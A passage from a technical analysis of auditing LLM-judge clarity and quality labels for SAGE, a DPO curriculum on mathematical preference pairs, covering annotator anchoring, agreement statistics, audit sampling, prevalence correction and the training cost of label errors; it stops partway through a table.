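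Wu and colleagues expected high agreement because they consider the task well defined. But the experts who labeled ProcessBench often disagreed even on the more precise task of finding the first wrong step. Whether an error is obvious also depends on the reader.

This defence covers only the clarity label, so Wu and colleagues appear not to have checked the quality scores, even though those scores help determine which pool each pair goes into.

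### How a suggested label influences people

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far people follow a model's suggestions. Crowdworkers assigned topic labels to 200 quotations from community conversations in New York, and five people read each quotation. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw no suggestions. The table compares the two groups. F1 penalizes both missing and unwarranted labels, and a perfect match scores 1.

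| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the majority's labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 score was higher only because the human labels changed. The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to contain. Human raters applied the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them.

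Carelessness probably wasn't the cause, since people given suggestions worked no faster and didn't fail significantly more comprehension questions. They did report more confidence in their answers.

The effect may be smaller for mathematics. Schroeder and colleagues chose an ambiguous task and hired crowdworkers, and they note that experts might resist suggestions better. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions, including 99 irrelevant tweets that it had labelled as comments.

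SAGE's clarity label has another problem, because the judge's reason and analysis may show a reviewer where the error is. The reviewer can still confirm that the solution is wrong but can no longer tell how hard the error would have been to find. This biases the reviewer toward the High label, just as hindsight may bias the judge.

In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations, annotators first labelled the conversations independently. They then saw the judge's label and explanation for each case where they had disagreed with it, and accepted many of the judge's labels. The study uses only the first round to measure agreement, and uses the second to understand the disputed cases.

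### Checks on other preference datasets

Most human checks of preference data test whether the chosen response is better than the rejected one. *COIG-P* (2025), a dataset of about a million Chinese preference pairs, used eight models to score responses and kept pairs with a score gap above 2. Two postgraduate students then checked 40 pairs from each of six subjects, judging whether the chosen response was both correct and better. The average accuracy was 90.83%.

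Mathematics had the lowest accuracy, at 85%. With only 40 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%. The average gives each subject equal weight, although 70% of the dataset is casual chat, where accuracy was 95%. Weighting the subjects by size raises the average to about 93%.

This is evidence that the higher-scored response is usually the better one when the gap between scores is large. It doesn't show whether a gap of 4 means a clearer preference than a gap of 3, because the students didn't rate how strong their preferences were and the filter had already removed the pairs with small gaps.

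In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how working conditions affect human labels. They trained reward models on pairs that people had checked in three ways and compared the models' average benchmark scores. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for the pair | 1.1 |
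| Also search engines, language models and a detailed procedure | 3.2 |

Labels from people working without tools are therefore not automatically a good standard. A person who can't check a calculation or run a piece of code may guess. But a language model helped write the guidelines, so some of the gain could reflect the model's influence on the annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues prohibited annotators from relying entirely on models, while the annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* couldn't use them at all. For an audit of mathematical solutions, calculators and algebra software would provide much of the benefit without suggesting a label.

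### Whether people agree on the strength of a preference

Agreement on preference strength is hard to measure. *HelpSteer2* (2024) had people rate the helpfulness of single responses from 0 to 4. Their weighted kappa was 0.465 at first and rose to 0.706 after stricter quality control. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which used preference ratings from −3 to +3, reached 0.89.

Much of that 0.89 could come from agreement on direction alone. Suppose two annotators always agree on which response is better but choose the strength (1, 2 or 3) at random. If all six ratings are equally common, the average squared distance between their ratings is 4/3, compared with 28/3 for two unrelated annotators. Their weighted kappa is

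$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{4/3}{28/3} \approx 0.86$$

even though they have no agreement on strength. To measure strength separately, a researcher can take the pairs on which the annotators agree about direction, drop the sign and calculate kappa for the remaining numbers. These two annotators would then get a kappa of 0.

Strength ratings also vary between groups of annotators. Wang and colleagues used one company for the general, science and code pairs, and its annotators most often chose "better", a strength of 2. Another company handled the multilingual pairs, and its annotators more often chose "slightly better". The first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. So a strength of 2 may not mean the same thing throughout the dataset.

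#### Does strength predict agreement?

A strength rating could be useful even if people apply the scale differently, as long as stronger preferences are more reliable. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether they are, using *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They set aside one annotator's rating, kept the case only if the other annotators agreed on which response was better, and checked whether the set-aside rating favored the same response.

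| Average strength from the other annotators | Ratings tested | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The two perfect results follow from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data, which left no pair with ratings more than two points apart and so removed the cases that could have contradicted the results. For example, if two annotators rate a pair +2 and the third prefers the other response, the third rating is −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the pair isn't in the dataset. A pair with such a dissenting rating can stay in the dataset only if the other two ratings are both +1.

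Khorasani and colleagues stress that their result applies only where the other annotators agree, and that preference strength isn't a calibrated measure of confidence. A fairer test would use all the original ratings, including the outliers. Stronger preferences probably are more reliable, but their test can't show by how much.

People agree much less on uncleaned chat data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25 among its annotators, whose choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Annotators should agree more on which answer is better in mathematical pairs, since one answer is wrong. But none of these figures measures agreement on how easily a reader would spot an error, which is what SAGE's judge has to assess.

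### How human disagreement limits the comparison

Studies often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge decided whether responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with one another was within 0.05 of the judge's. A judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other on a yes-or-no question with a clear rule.

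On other tasks, model-human agreement falls further below human-human agreement. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.724 between people. Instructing GPT-5.4 to be conservative raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to only 0.48, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. The study treats 0.724 as the ceiling for a judge, and GPT-5.4's 0.48 is about two thirds of that.

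A judge can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. A perfect judge would agree with either of them 90% of the time, and with the majority of three such people 97% of the time. A judge that agrees with one person 82% of the time is as accurate as an individual and can still improve.

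Agreement with human raters can favour a worse judge when the raters share a mistake. If two raters miss the same false step and call a solution nearly sound, a judge that also misses it will agree with them more closely than one that finds it.

A judge can also agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, yet make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when a user disputes their answer. On the hardest distinction, which had four categories, the judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But on the responses where both people chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. With the categories reduced to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the figure rose to 85.2%.

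SAGE's three clarity levels may behave the same way. A judge could be good at separating obvious errors from the rest but poor at distinguishing Medium from Low. Merging those two levels would raise agreement but also remove the group that Wu and colleagues consider most useful late in training.

#### Agreement on order but not on level

A judge that gives numerical scores can put solutions in the right order and still be too harsh or too generous. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier evidence that high agreement can hide such differences, so it reports the average difference between the judge's scores and people's. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human scores broadly rose with the judge's but covered a narrower range, as people scored higher than the judge at the low end of the scale and slightly lower at the high end.

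The same pattern would matter in SAGE, where a slightly too harsh judge keeps High-clarity pairs out of the hard pool even if it ranks every solution correctly.

### Designing an audit

An audit should collect human ratings before anyone sees the judge's. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) did this in a check of 105 responses, in which the rater couldn't see the automated label, the model's name or the original prompt. The study reports how often the labels matched for each class, and acknowledges that one rater's ratings can't show whether another person would agree.

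For SAGE, an audit could have four stages:

1. At least two people with enough mathematical training read each rejected solution without the chosen one. They know that the final answer is wrong, look for the first error and record how long it takes them to find it.
2. They read the chosen solution, then assign a clarity label and a quality score using the judge's rubric.
3. A third person settles the disagreements. The developer keeps the original ratings to measure agreement between people.
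4. The raters see the judge's labels and reasons for the remaining disputes. The developer records any changes of mind separately, since the judge may have found a real error that people missed.

The search time in the first stage measures clarity without depending on anyone's idea of "obvious". If raters regularly need ten minutes to find an error in a High-clarity solution, the label is doubtful. But long solutions take longer to read, so the developer should compare search times for solutions of similar length.

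If people disagree often in the second stage, the rubric may be the cause. Rewriting it can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people, so the developer should test any new wording on human raters too.

#### Choosing the pairs

A simple random sample of 600 pairs would contain only about nine with Low clarity. Sampling by label, as Wu and colleagues did, makes it possible to include more. Sampling by both clarity and quality is better still, because hidden errors are more likely among High-clarity pairs with a quality score of 4 or 5, where the judge rated the reasoning as good but the error as obvious. The sample sizes below are one possible choice.

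| Labels | Pairs in the dataset | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, any score | 59 | All |
| High clarity, score 4 or 5 | About 125 | All |
| High clarity, score 3 | About 220 | 75 |
| High clarity, score 2 | 1,728 | 150 |
| High clarity, score 1 | 946 | 50 |
| Medium clarity, any score | 1,057 | 150 |

The total is about 610 pairs, slightly more than Wu and colleagues checked. At ten minutes per rating, two raters would need about 200 hours in total, and more for longer solutions. Automatic labelling costs only $3, so this much human work is easier to justify if the developer plans to reuse the rubric on larger datasets. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 judges with people, three experts rated each of 1,994 samples.

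Within each group, the sample should include both sources of rejected solutions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that a judge's preference for certain models can distort comparisons even when overall agreement looks high.

#### Which figures to report

Because the labels are ordered, the developer should report weighted kappa between human raters and between the judge and human raters. For the quality score, the developer also needs to report the average difference between the judge's and human raters' scores, and the share of pairs that the human labels would put in the same pool as the judge's labels.

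Rare labels need separate results because overall measures can give opposite impressions of how well raters agree on them. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), annotators agreed on 95% of labels, but kappa was only moderate because one label was far more common than the other. The study therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance and was 0.945.

AC1 would be misleading for SAGE's Low label. In the previous section's invented example, the judge misses most of the hidden errors, yet AC1 is still 0.97. Kappa is only 0.43, which better reflects the judge's weakness on the label that matters. The clearest approach is to report both the share of the judge's Low labels that people confirm and the share of people's Low labels that the judge also gives.

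### Correcting the estimated proportions

An audit can also correct the judge's estimate of how common each label is. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) compares two ways to do this, both of which start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each automatic label occurs with each human label.

The first method, the calibration estimator, estimates how people would label the pairs that received a given automatic label. It suits an audit that samples by the judge's label. The example below uses SAGE's real label counts but invented audit results, and for simplicity it samples by clarity alone.

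| Judge's label | Pairs in the dataset | Pairs checked | People say High | People say Medium | People say Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,018 | 300 | 285 | 12 | 3 |
| Medium | 1,057 | 200 | 16 | 172 | 12 |
| Low | 59 | 59 | 3 | 14 | 42 |

People call 1% of the sampled High pairs Low, which implies about 30 such pairs among all 3,018. They also call 6% of the Medium pairs Low, which implies about 63 among the 1,057. Adding the 42 confirmed Low pairs gives

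$$0.01 \times 3{,}018 + 0.06 \times 1{,}057 + 42 \approx 136$$

So the dataset would contain about 136 Low-clarity pairs instead of 59. The judge would have found only 42 of them, or 31%, even though its labels matched people's on 89% of the sample. The estimate of 136 is rough, with a 95% interval of about 90 to 180, because it rests on only 15 pairs that the judge had labelled High or Medium.

#### Using the error rates on another dataset

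The second method uses the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it when the true proportions differ between the audited data and the new data. For a yes-or-no label, the corrected proportion is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of pairs that the judge gives the label, $q_1$ is the share of true cases that it detects, and $q_0$ is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. In the invented audit, $q_1 = 0.31$ and $q_0 = 0.996$ for the Low label. If the same judge labelled 3% of a new dataset Low, the corrected estimate would be about 8.4%.

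This result is very sensitive to $q_1$. Given the interval of 90 to 180 pairs, $q_1$ could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.47, and the corrected estimate then ranges from roughly 5.5% to 11%. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the denominator, known as Youden's J, is small for a weak judge, so dividing by it magnifies every error in the audit.

The method also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on the new data. Fiedler found that they can differ greatly depending on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Using one model's error rates for both can make the worse model look better. In SAGE, a developer should therefore estimate the error rates separately for DeepScaleR's solutions and for those of the 32-billion-parameter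 model.

Correcting a judge isn't always better than using human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the same number of human labels. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Either correction shows how many pairs are mislabelled but not which ones, and that isn't enough for SAGE, which has to place each pair in a pool. The audit can still show which labels are wrong more often. In the invented example, about 1 in 17 of the judge's Medium pairs should be Low, compared with 1 in 100 of its High pairs, so a developer with a limited budget for relabelling should start with the Medium pairs.

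## What the labels do in training and what their errors cost

Whether relabelling is worth the effort depends on how training uses the labels. Developers can use them in three ways:

- Ordering: the model trains on easy pairs first and harder ones later, as in SAGE.
- Filtering: the model trains only on selected pairs, such as those with the largest score gaps.
- Weighting: the model trains on every pair, but the grade sets how strongly each one counts, as in SP2DPO.

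A wrong grade can therefore delay a pair, remove it, or make training on it too strong or too weak, but it doesn't change which response the model learns to prefer.

### Ordering: what SAGE's pools add

SAGE's pools mainly affect how early or late the model sees a pair. The share of easy pairs among the candidates falls from 90% to 40%. Over that whole period, the candidates average 65% easy, 25% medium and 10% hard, which almost exactly matches the dataset. Hard pairs come later but don't make up a larger share of the candidates overall.

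In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues removed parts of SAGE one at a time. The table shows accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva | Gaokao | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 54.6 | 16.9 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| All pairs, without SAGE | 74.7 | 56.2 | 19.5 | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| SAGE | 74.8 | 57.2 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
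| SAGE without the pools | 74.5 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| SAGE without the later selection | 73.9 | 55.3 | 17.5 | 47.1 | 48.5 |

Removing the pools lowers performance by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Removing the later selection, which uses the model's current responses to the pairs and not the judge's labels, lowers it by 0.9 to 3.3 points.

These figures come from single runs. When Wu and colleagues repeated SAGE with five random seeds, its scores on the four benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.1 points. A difference between two runs includes the chance variation of both, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large, or 0.6 to 1.6 points. Removing the pools lowered the score by less than one of these larger standard deviations on every benchmark, while removing the later selection lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 of them. Removing the pools lowered all four scores, but this is only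 slight evidence of a real effect because the scores come from the same two trained models.

In the last row, which uses the pools without the later selection, the model scored lower on all four benchmarks than with ordinary training on all pairs. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that ordering the pairs by the judge's labels helps by itself.

SAGE as a whole seems to work. Over five seeds, it averaged 37.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 36.1 for ordinary training, and a difference that consistent would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.008). Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the version without pools, so this result doesn't show how much the pools contributed.

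Their untested claim that any other estimate of difficulty would work as well as the judge is plausible, because how a developer fills the pools can't matter much if the pools themselves have little effect. A direct test would shuffle the labels among the pairs, which keeps the pool sizes but removes any connection with difficulty. If SAGE did equally well with shuffled labels, it wouldn't need the judge. A developer would need about ten runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.75 points, which is the average loss from removing the pools.

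Fixed labels may add little because a pair's value changes as the model learns. Wu and colleagues ranked all 4,134 pairs by estimated usefulness to the model at three points in training, and the correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5. The judge grades each pair once, before training, so its labels can't reflect these changes.

### Filtering: 5,000 pairs against 16,500

Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B traces. They ranked the pairs by score gap on each of the judge's five dimensions and trained on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Training on all 16,500 pairs gave 60% accuracy on hard mathematics benchmarks, and training on the sets of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that. Training on the top 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points over the untrained model.

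This shows that 5,000 pairs can be enough, but not that they have to be the pairs with the largest gaps, because Lee and colleagues don't report results for a random subset of the same size. If 5,000 random pairs had also reached 60%, using the judge to select pairs would not have improved the result.

Wu and colleagues did train on random subsets the same size as the data SAGE used. All four of their models did worse with the random subset than with the full dataset, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. If random subsets of Lee and colleagues' data also did worse, the judge's selection was useful. But Wu and colleagues started with only 4,134 pairs, and a small dataset probably has fewer redundant pairs to lose.

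Filtering by gap also selects for higher-quality chosen traces. On a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 3.5 is possible only if the chosen trace scores at least 4.5. Any benefit could therefore come from better chosen traces instead of their contrast with the rejected ones. A developer could separate these effects by comparing large and small gaps among pairs whose chosen traces have the same score.

### Weighting: SP2DPO against fixed and random values

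SP2DPO gives each pair its own β, based on the judges' magnitude and confidence ratings. He and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 using the length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's, adjusted for length. In the table, a "version" is one combination of judges and prompts.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
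|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| Random β for each pair | 6.02 | 39.35 | not run | 32.02 |
| DPO, best of three fixed β values | 7.45 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.80 |
| SP2DPO, all judges and prompts combined | 6.82 | 41.02 | not run | 34.19 |
| SP2DPO, average of all versions | 6.60 | 41.08 | 28.64 | 32.69 |
| SP2DPO, best version | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

The best version of SP2DPO beats DPO on two of the four models, by 0.10 points for Qwen and 1.07 for Gemma. He et al. picked it from 13 versions for Qwen and 16 for Gemma, using the same benchmark that measured the gain, while the best DPO run was one of only three. For Gemma, the SP2DPO versions scored the same on average as the best DPO run. Across all four models, only 9 of 54 SP2DPO results beat DPO.

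The comparison with random β values is more favourable, with the combined version ahead by 0.8 to 2.2 points on all three models tested. However, 6 of the 45 versions tried on those models did no better than random.

The random values may also have been a weak baseline. They average 0.165, and the overall level of β strongly affects scores. With a fixed β, Qwen scored 7.45 at 0.1 but only 5.14 at 0.3. If the judges' values averaged closer to 0.1, SP2DPO could outscore the random values without using any information about individual pairs. Shuffling the judges' own values among the pairs would be a fairer control.

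The wording of the judge's prompt may also affect the trained model. With Gemini as the only judge, Mistral scored 20.98 when the judge was given the cautious prompt and 31.23 when it was given the comparative one. Each score comes from a single run, so the low one could also be due to a training failure.

The practical argument for SP2DPO is that it avoids a search for the best fixed β. But the combined version needs about 540,000 judge calls, while the search needs only two extra training runs per model. The labels would save money only if they were used to train many models.

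### Does the rejected response matter?

A grade is useful only if it identifies pairs that train the model well. In several experiments, improving the chosen responses helped, but the results differ on whether the rejected response should be much worse than the chosen one or only slightly worse.

#### The case for the chosen response

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on UltraFeedback prompts.

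| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response raised the chat score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by only 2.9. In a separate test with identical chosen responses, a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one.

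The rejected response still has a small but fairly regular effect, since the chat score rises at every step as that response gets worse. The dominance of the chosen response is also a finding about chat and may not hold for mathematics. On GSM8K, the only mathematics benchmark in the test, scores span only 1.8 points whether the chosen or the rejected response varies.

Pan and colleagues also derive the model that DPO would produce if training reached its ideal end point:

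$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses. Training makes a response more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The formula assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently.

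An invented example shows why the rejected responses could still matter. Suppose 50% of a model's solutions are correct, 40% contain a subtle error and 10% are gibberish. Among the chosen responses, the shares are 90%, 8% and 2%. The table shows the result for β = 1 with two sets of rejected responses.

| Rejected responses | Correct after training | Slip after training | Gibberish after training |
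|---|---|---|---|
| 10% correct, 80% slips, 10% gibberish | 98.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% correct, 10% slips, 80% gibberish | 93.3% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

The model improves greatly in both cases, as Pan and colleagues would expect. But it slips seven times as often when most of the rejected responses are gibberish. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a model needs some deceptive errors in its training data, at least when the chosen responses aren't perfect.

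#### The case for moderate or small gaps

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same Tülu 3 model and also used DPO on general prompts. An LLM judge scored each response from 0 to 9. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average across six benchmarks, 1.3 points above pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 points above pairs with a gap of 4 or more. High absolute scores mattered more. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.

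Both studies favour good chosen responses, but Pan and colleagues found that wide gaps help slightly, while He, Zhang and colleagues found that they hurt substantially. Both used the same starting model, so it can't explain the difference, but the prompts may. Pan and colleagues compared different rejected responses to the same prompts. He, Zhang and colleagues sorted pairs by gap, and wide gaps are more common on prompts where responses vary a lot in quality. They found separately that such prompts make worse training data. When they added moderate gaps to a fuller recipe, the average rose by only 0.45 points.

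In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) argue for small quality gaps between paired responses. For their Donkey dataset, GPT-4o answered each of 10,000 open-ended prompts twice, so both responses are usually good. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, and compared Donkey with datasets that have larger gaps.

| Source of the responses | Average gap, out of 10 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MATH-500 |
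|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 37.7 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o for both (Donkey) | 1.2 | 52.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o against a 1-billion-parameter Llama | 5.5 | 52.4 | 16.8 |
| The small Llama for both | 4.8 | 43.3 | 16.6 |
| Open-ended part of UltraFeedback | 5.5 | 53.2 | 12.8 |

The second and third rows make the cleanest comparison because they use the same prompts and GPT-4o supplied the better responses in both. A much wider gap barely changed the chat score, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' findings, but it lowered the mathematics score by 4.6 points, or 23 of the 500 problems.

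This loss is a side effect of training on open-ended prompts, so it doesn't show that small gaps teach mathematics better. It may also depend on the training method. Pan and colleagues' models gained 2 to 4 points on GSM8K after training on UltraFeedback prompts, even with wide gaps. Pan and colleagues trained a larger model and used a reference model to keep it near its starting point, while Yin and Shi trained a smaller model without a reference model and went through the data six times.

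#### What this means for mathematical pairs

Lee and colleagues trained on mathematics, which makes their experiments closer to SAGE. When stronger models wrote the chosen traces, mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose. Since only the chosen traces changed, these gains could come from their higher quality, from a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected traces, or from both.

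None of these experiments varied how plausible a wrong mathematical solution is, the property SAGE's labels are meant to capture. SAGE's chosen solutions all come from DeepSeek-R1, so their quality probably varies less than in a chat dataset, and the labels mostly sort pairs by their rejected solutions. If rejected quality has only a small effect in mathematics too, that would help explain why removing the pools hurt results so little.

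The source of each response may matter as much as its grade. He, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of combining the trained model's own responses with other models' responses. When either kind could be chosen or rejected, the average score on three benchmarks was 29.4. It fell to 23.4 when the model's own responses were always chosen, and to 15.9, below the untrained model's 16.9, when they were always rejected. The model may learn to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality. SAGE's chosen and rejected solutions also come from different models, though none of those is the model in training. SAGE's labels can't correct for this difference in source, because it is present at every level of clarity.

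### Judges and reward models as selectors

A developer can also measure the gap with a reward model, which needs no rubric and rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. When He, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches for building pairs, data labelled by Llama 3.1 70B as a judge gave results 1.4 points higher on average than data labelled by a Skywork reward model. Yet the reward model scored much higher on RewardBench (94.3 against 84.0), which tests how well a model picks the preferred response. Accuracy on such a test therefore does not reliably predict how useful the labels will be in training.

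The simplest judging method also produced the best training data. A short prompt that scored one response at a time gave an average of 43.5, compared with 40.3 for pairwise scoring with detailed guidelines and explanations. A single score at temperature 0 beat the average of five sampled scores by 1.9 points, even though averaging usually makes scores agree better with human preferences. This may be because whole-number scores often tie, and tied responses can't form a pair. Averaging breaks the ties, often by tiny amounts, and so lets in pairs with almost no real difference.

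Yin and Shi labelled Donkey with two reward models and two small LLM judges, then trained on each set of labels.

| Labeller | Type | Agreement with Skywork | AlpacaEval 2.0 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Reward model | | 48.2 |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 63% | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | LLM judge | 58% | 49.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | LLM judge | 53% | 54.8 |

The Gemma judge's labels matched Skywork's only slightly more often than chance, but training on them gave the best result. The trained model was also a Gemma, so similarities between the two models may have helped. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, Skywork's labels beat ArmoRM's by 4.6 points. Very different labels can apparently be useful when both responses are good.

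Selecting pairs on which two reward models agreed worked better than selecting by one model's ranking. Yin and Shi kept the roughly 6,000 pairs on which Skywork and ArmoRM agreed, and the model trained on them averaged 55.9 on the two chat tests. Training on the same number of pairs picked by either reward model alone gave an average of about 52. Requiring more judges to agree didn't help, because too few pairs remained. Four judges left only 3,000 pairs, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 52.2 to 46.7.

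These comparisons concern which response is better or how to pick chat pairs, and don't test a judge's clarity label against a reward-model gap on the same mathematical pairs. To test that, a developer would select equal numbers of pairs by clarity label, by reward-model gap, and at random, with chosen solutions of similar quality in all three groups. A reward model is simpler if the developer only wants to find large gaps, but a judge is more useful for identifying what kind of error the rejected solution contains.

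### The cost of a wrong direction

A label with the wrong direction trains the model to prefer the worse response. Yin and Shi measured the harm by deliberately changing labels. The table shows the average of the two chat tests.

| Labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 42.6 |
| Labels on which both reward models agree | About 6,000 | 55.9 |
| The same labels, all reversed | About 6,000 | 36.6 |
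| Random labels on every pair | 10,000 | 46.4 |
| Agreed labels, with random labels on disputed pairs | 10,000 | 54.6 |

Reversing every label lowered the score by 19 points and left the model worse than before training. Random labels, which are wrong about half the time, gave a score almost exactly halfway between those for the agreed and reversed labels. If the relationship is roughly linear, reversing 1% of the labels lowers the score by about 0.2 points. This estimate is rough because it rests on three results and the random labels covered more pairs.

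Errors on close pairs seem to do less damage. The two reward models disagreed on about 3,700 pairs, so labeling those pairs at random would mislabel about 18% of the dataset. The linear estimate gives a loss of about 3.5 points, but the actual loss was 1.2. When two responses are almost equally good, training the model to prefer the wrong one does little harm.

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm than random ones. In Huang and Goyal's experiment, always choosing the stronger model's response left the trained model worse than before training, although only about 30% of the labels differed from the reward model's. Random errors partly cancel each other, but these errors all favoured the stronger model's style, so the trained model could learn that style.

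#### Why reversed pairs gain influence

The DPO loss gives reversed pairs more influence as training proceeds. Suppose 5% of the labels are reversed, and the model has learned to prefer the better response in every pair. If the correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 2 and the reversed ones a margin of −2, the loss has slopes of 0.12 and 0.88 respectively. Weighted by their share of the data, the reversed pairs contribute 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.044 to the gradient, against 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.114 from the correctly labelled pairs. If the pairs are otherwise similar, the reversed 5% cancel almost 40% of the correctly labelled pairs' contribution.

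SAGE's later selection could make this worse because it favours pairs that the model orders wrongly with confidence. Leaving aside response length and a small smoothing term, a pair's selection score is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} = e^{-m}$$

where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's confidence in the labelled order. A pair with a margin of −2 scores about 55 times as high as one with a margin of 2. SAGE applies the formula to each response separately and adds the results, but the tendency is the same. It can't tell a real mistake by the model from a mistake in the label, so it would tend to keep reversed pairs while discarding many good ones.

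#### An apparent exception

Lee and colleagues found that a model improved even when they trained it to prefer solutions with wrong answers over solutions with correct ones. They trained on four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions to the same 3,500 problems. Average math accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and the usual combination, correct over incorrect, did best.

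Direction may still matter. At the first step of DPO, swapping the two responses in a pair exactly reverses the update, so an update that helps in one direction should hurt in the other. If both directions end in a gain, something else probably contributed. Lee and colleagues used the best-performing checkpoint of each run, and picking the best of several can make random variation look like improvement. The final answer is also only one part of quality, so a solution with the wrong answer may sometimes have contained the better reasoning.

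### The cost of a wrong clarity label

A wrong clarity label leaves the direction intact, so its cost is usually smaller. It depends on how the developer uses the label.

The main effect in SAGE is a delay. If the later selection kept a steadily falling share of candidates and did not favour any pool, the schedule would treat the pools as follows.

| Pool | Average point at which a pair becomes a candidate | Chance that the model trains on it |
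|---|---|---|
| Easy | 44% of the way through | 74% |
| Medium | 60% | 64% |
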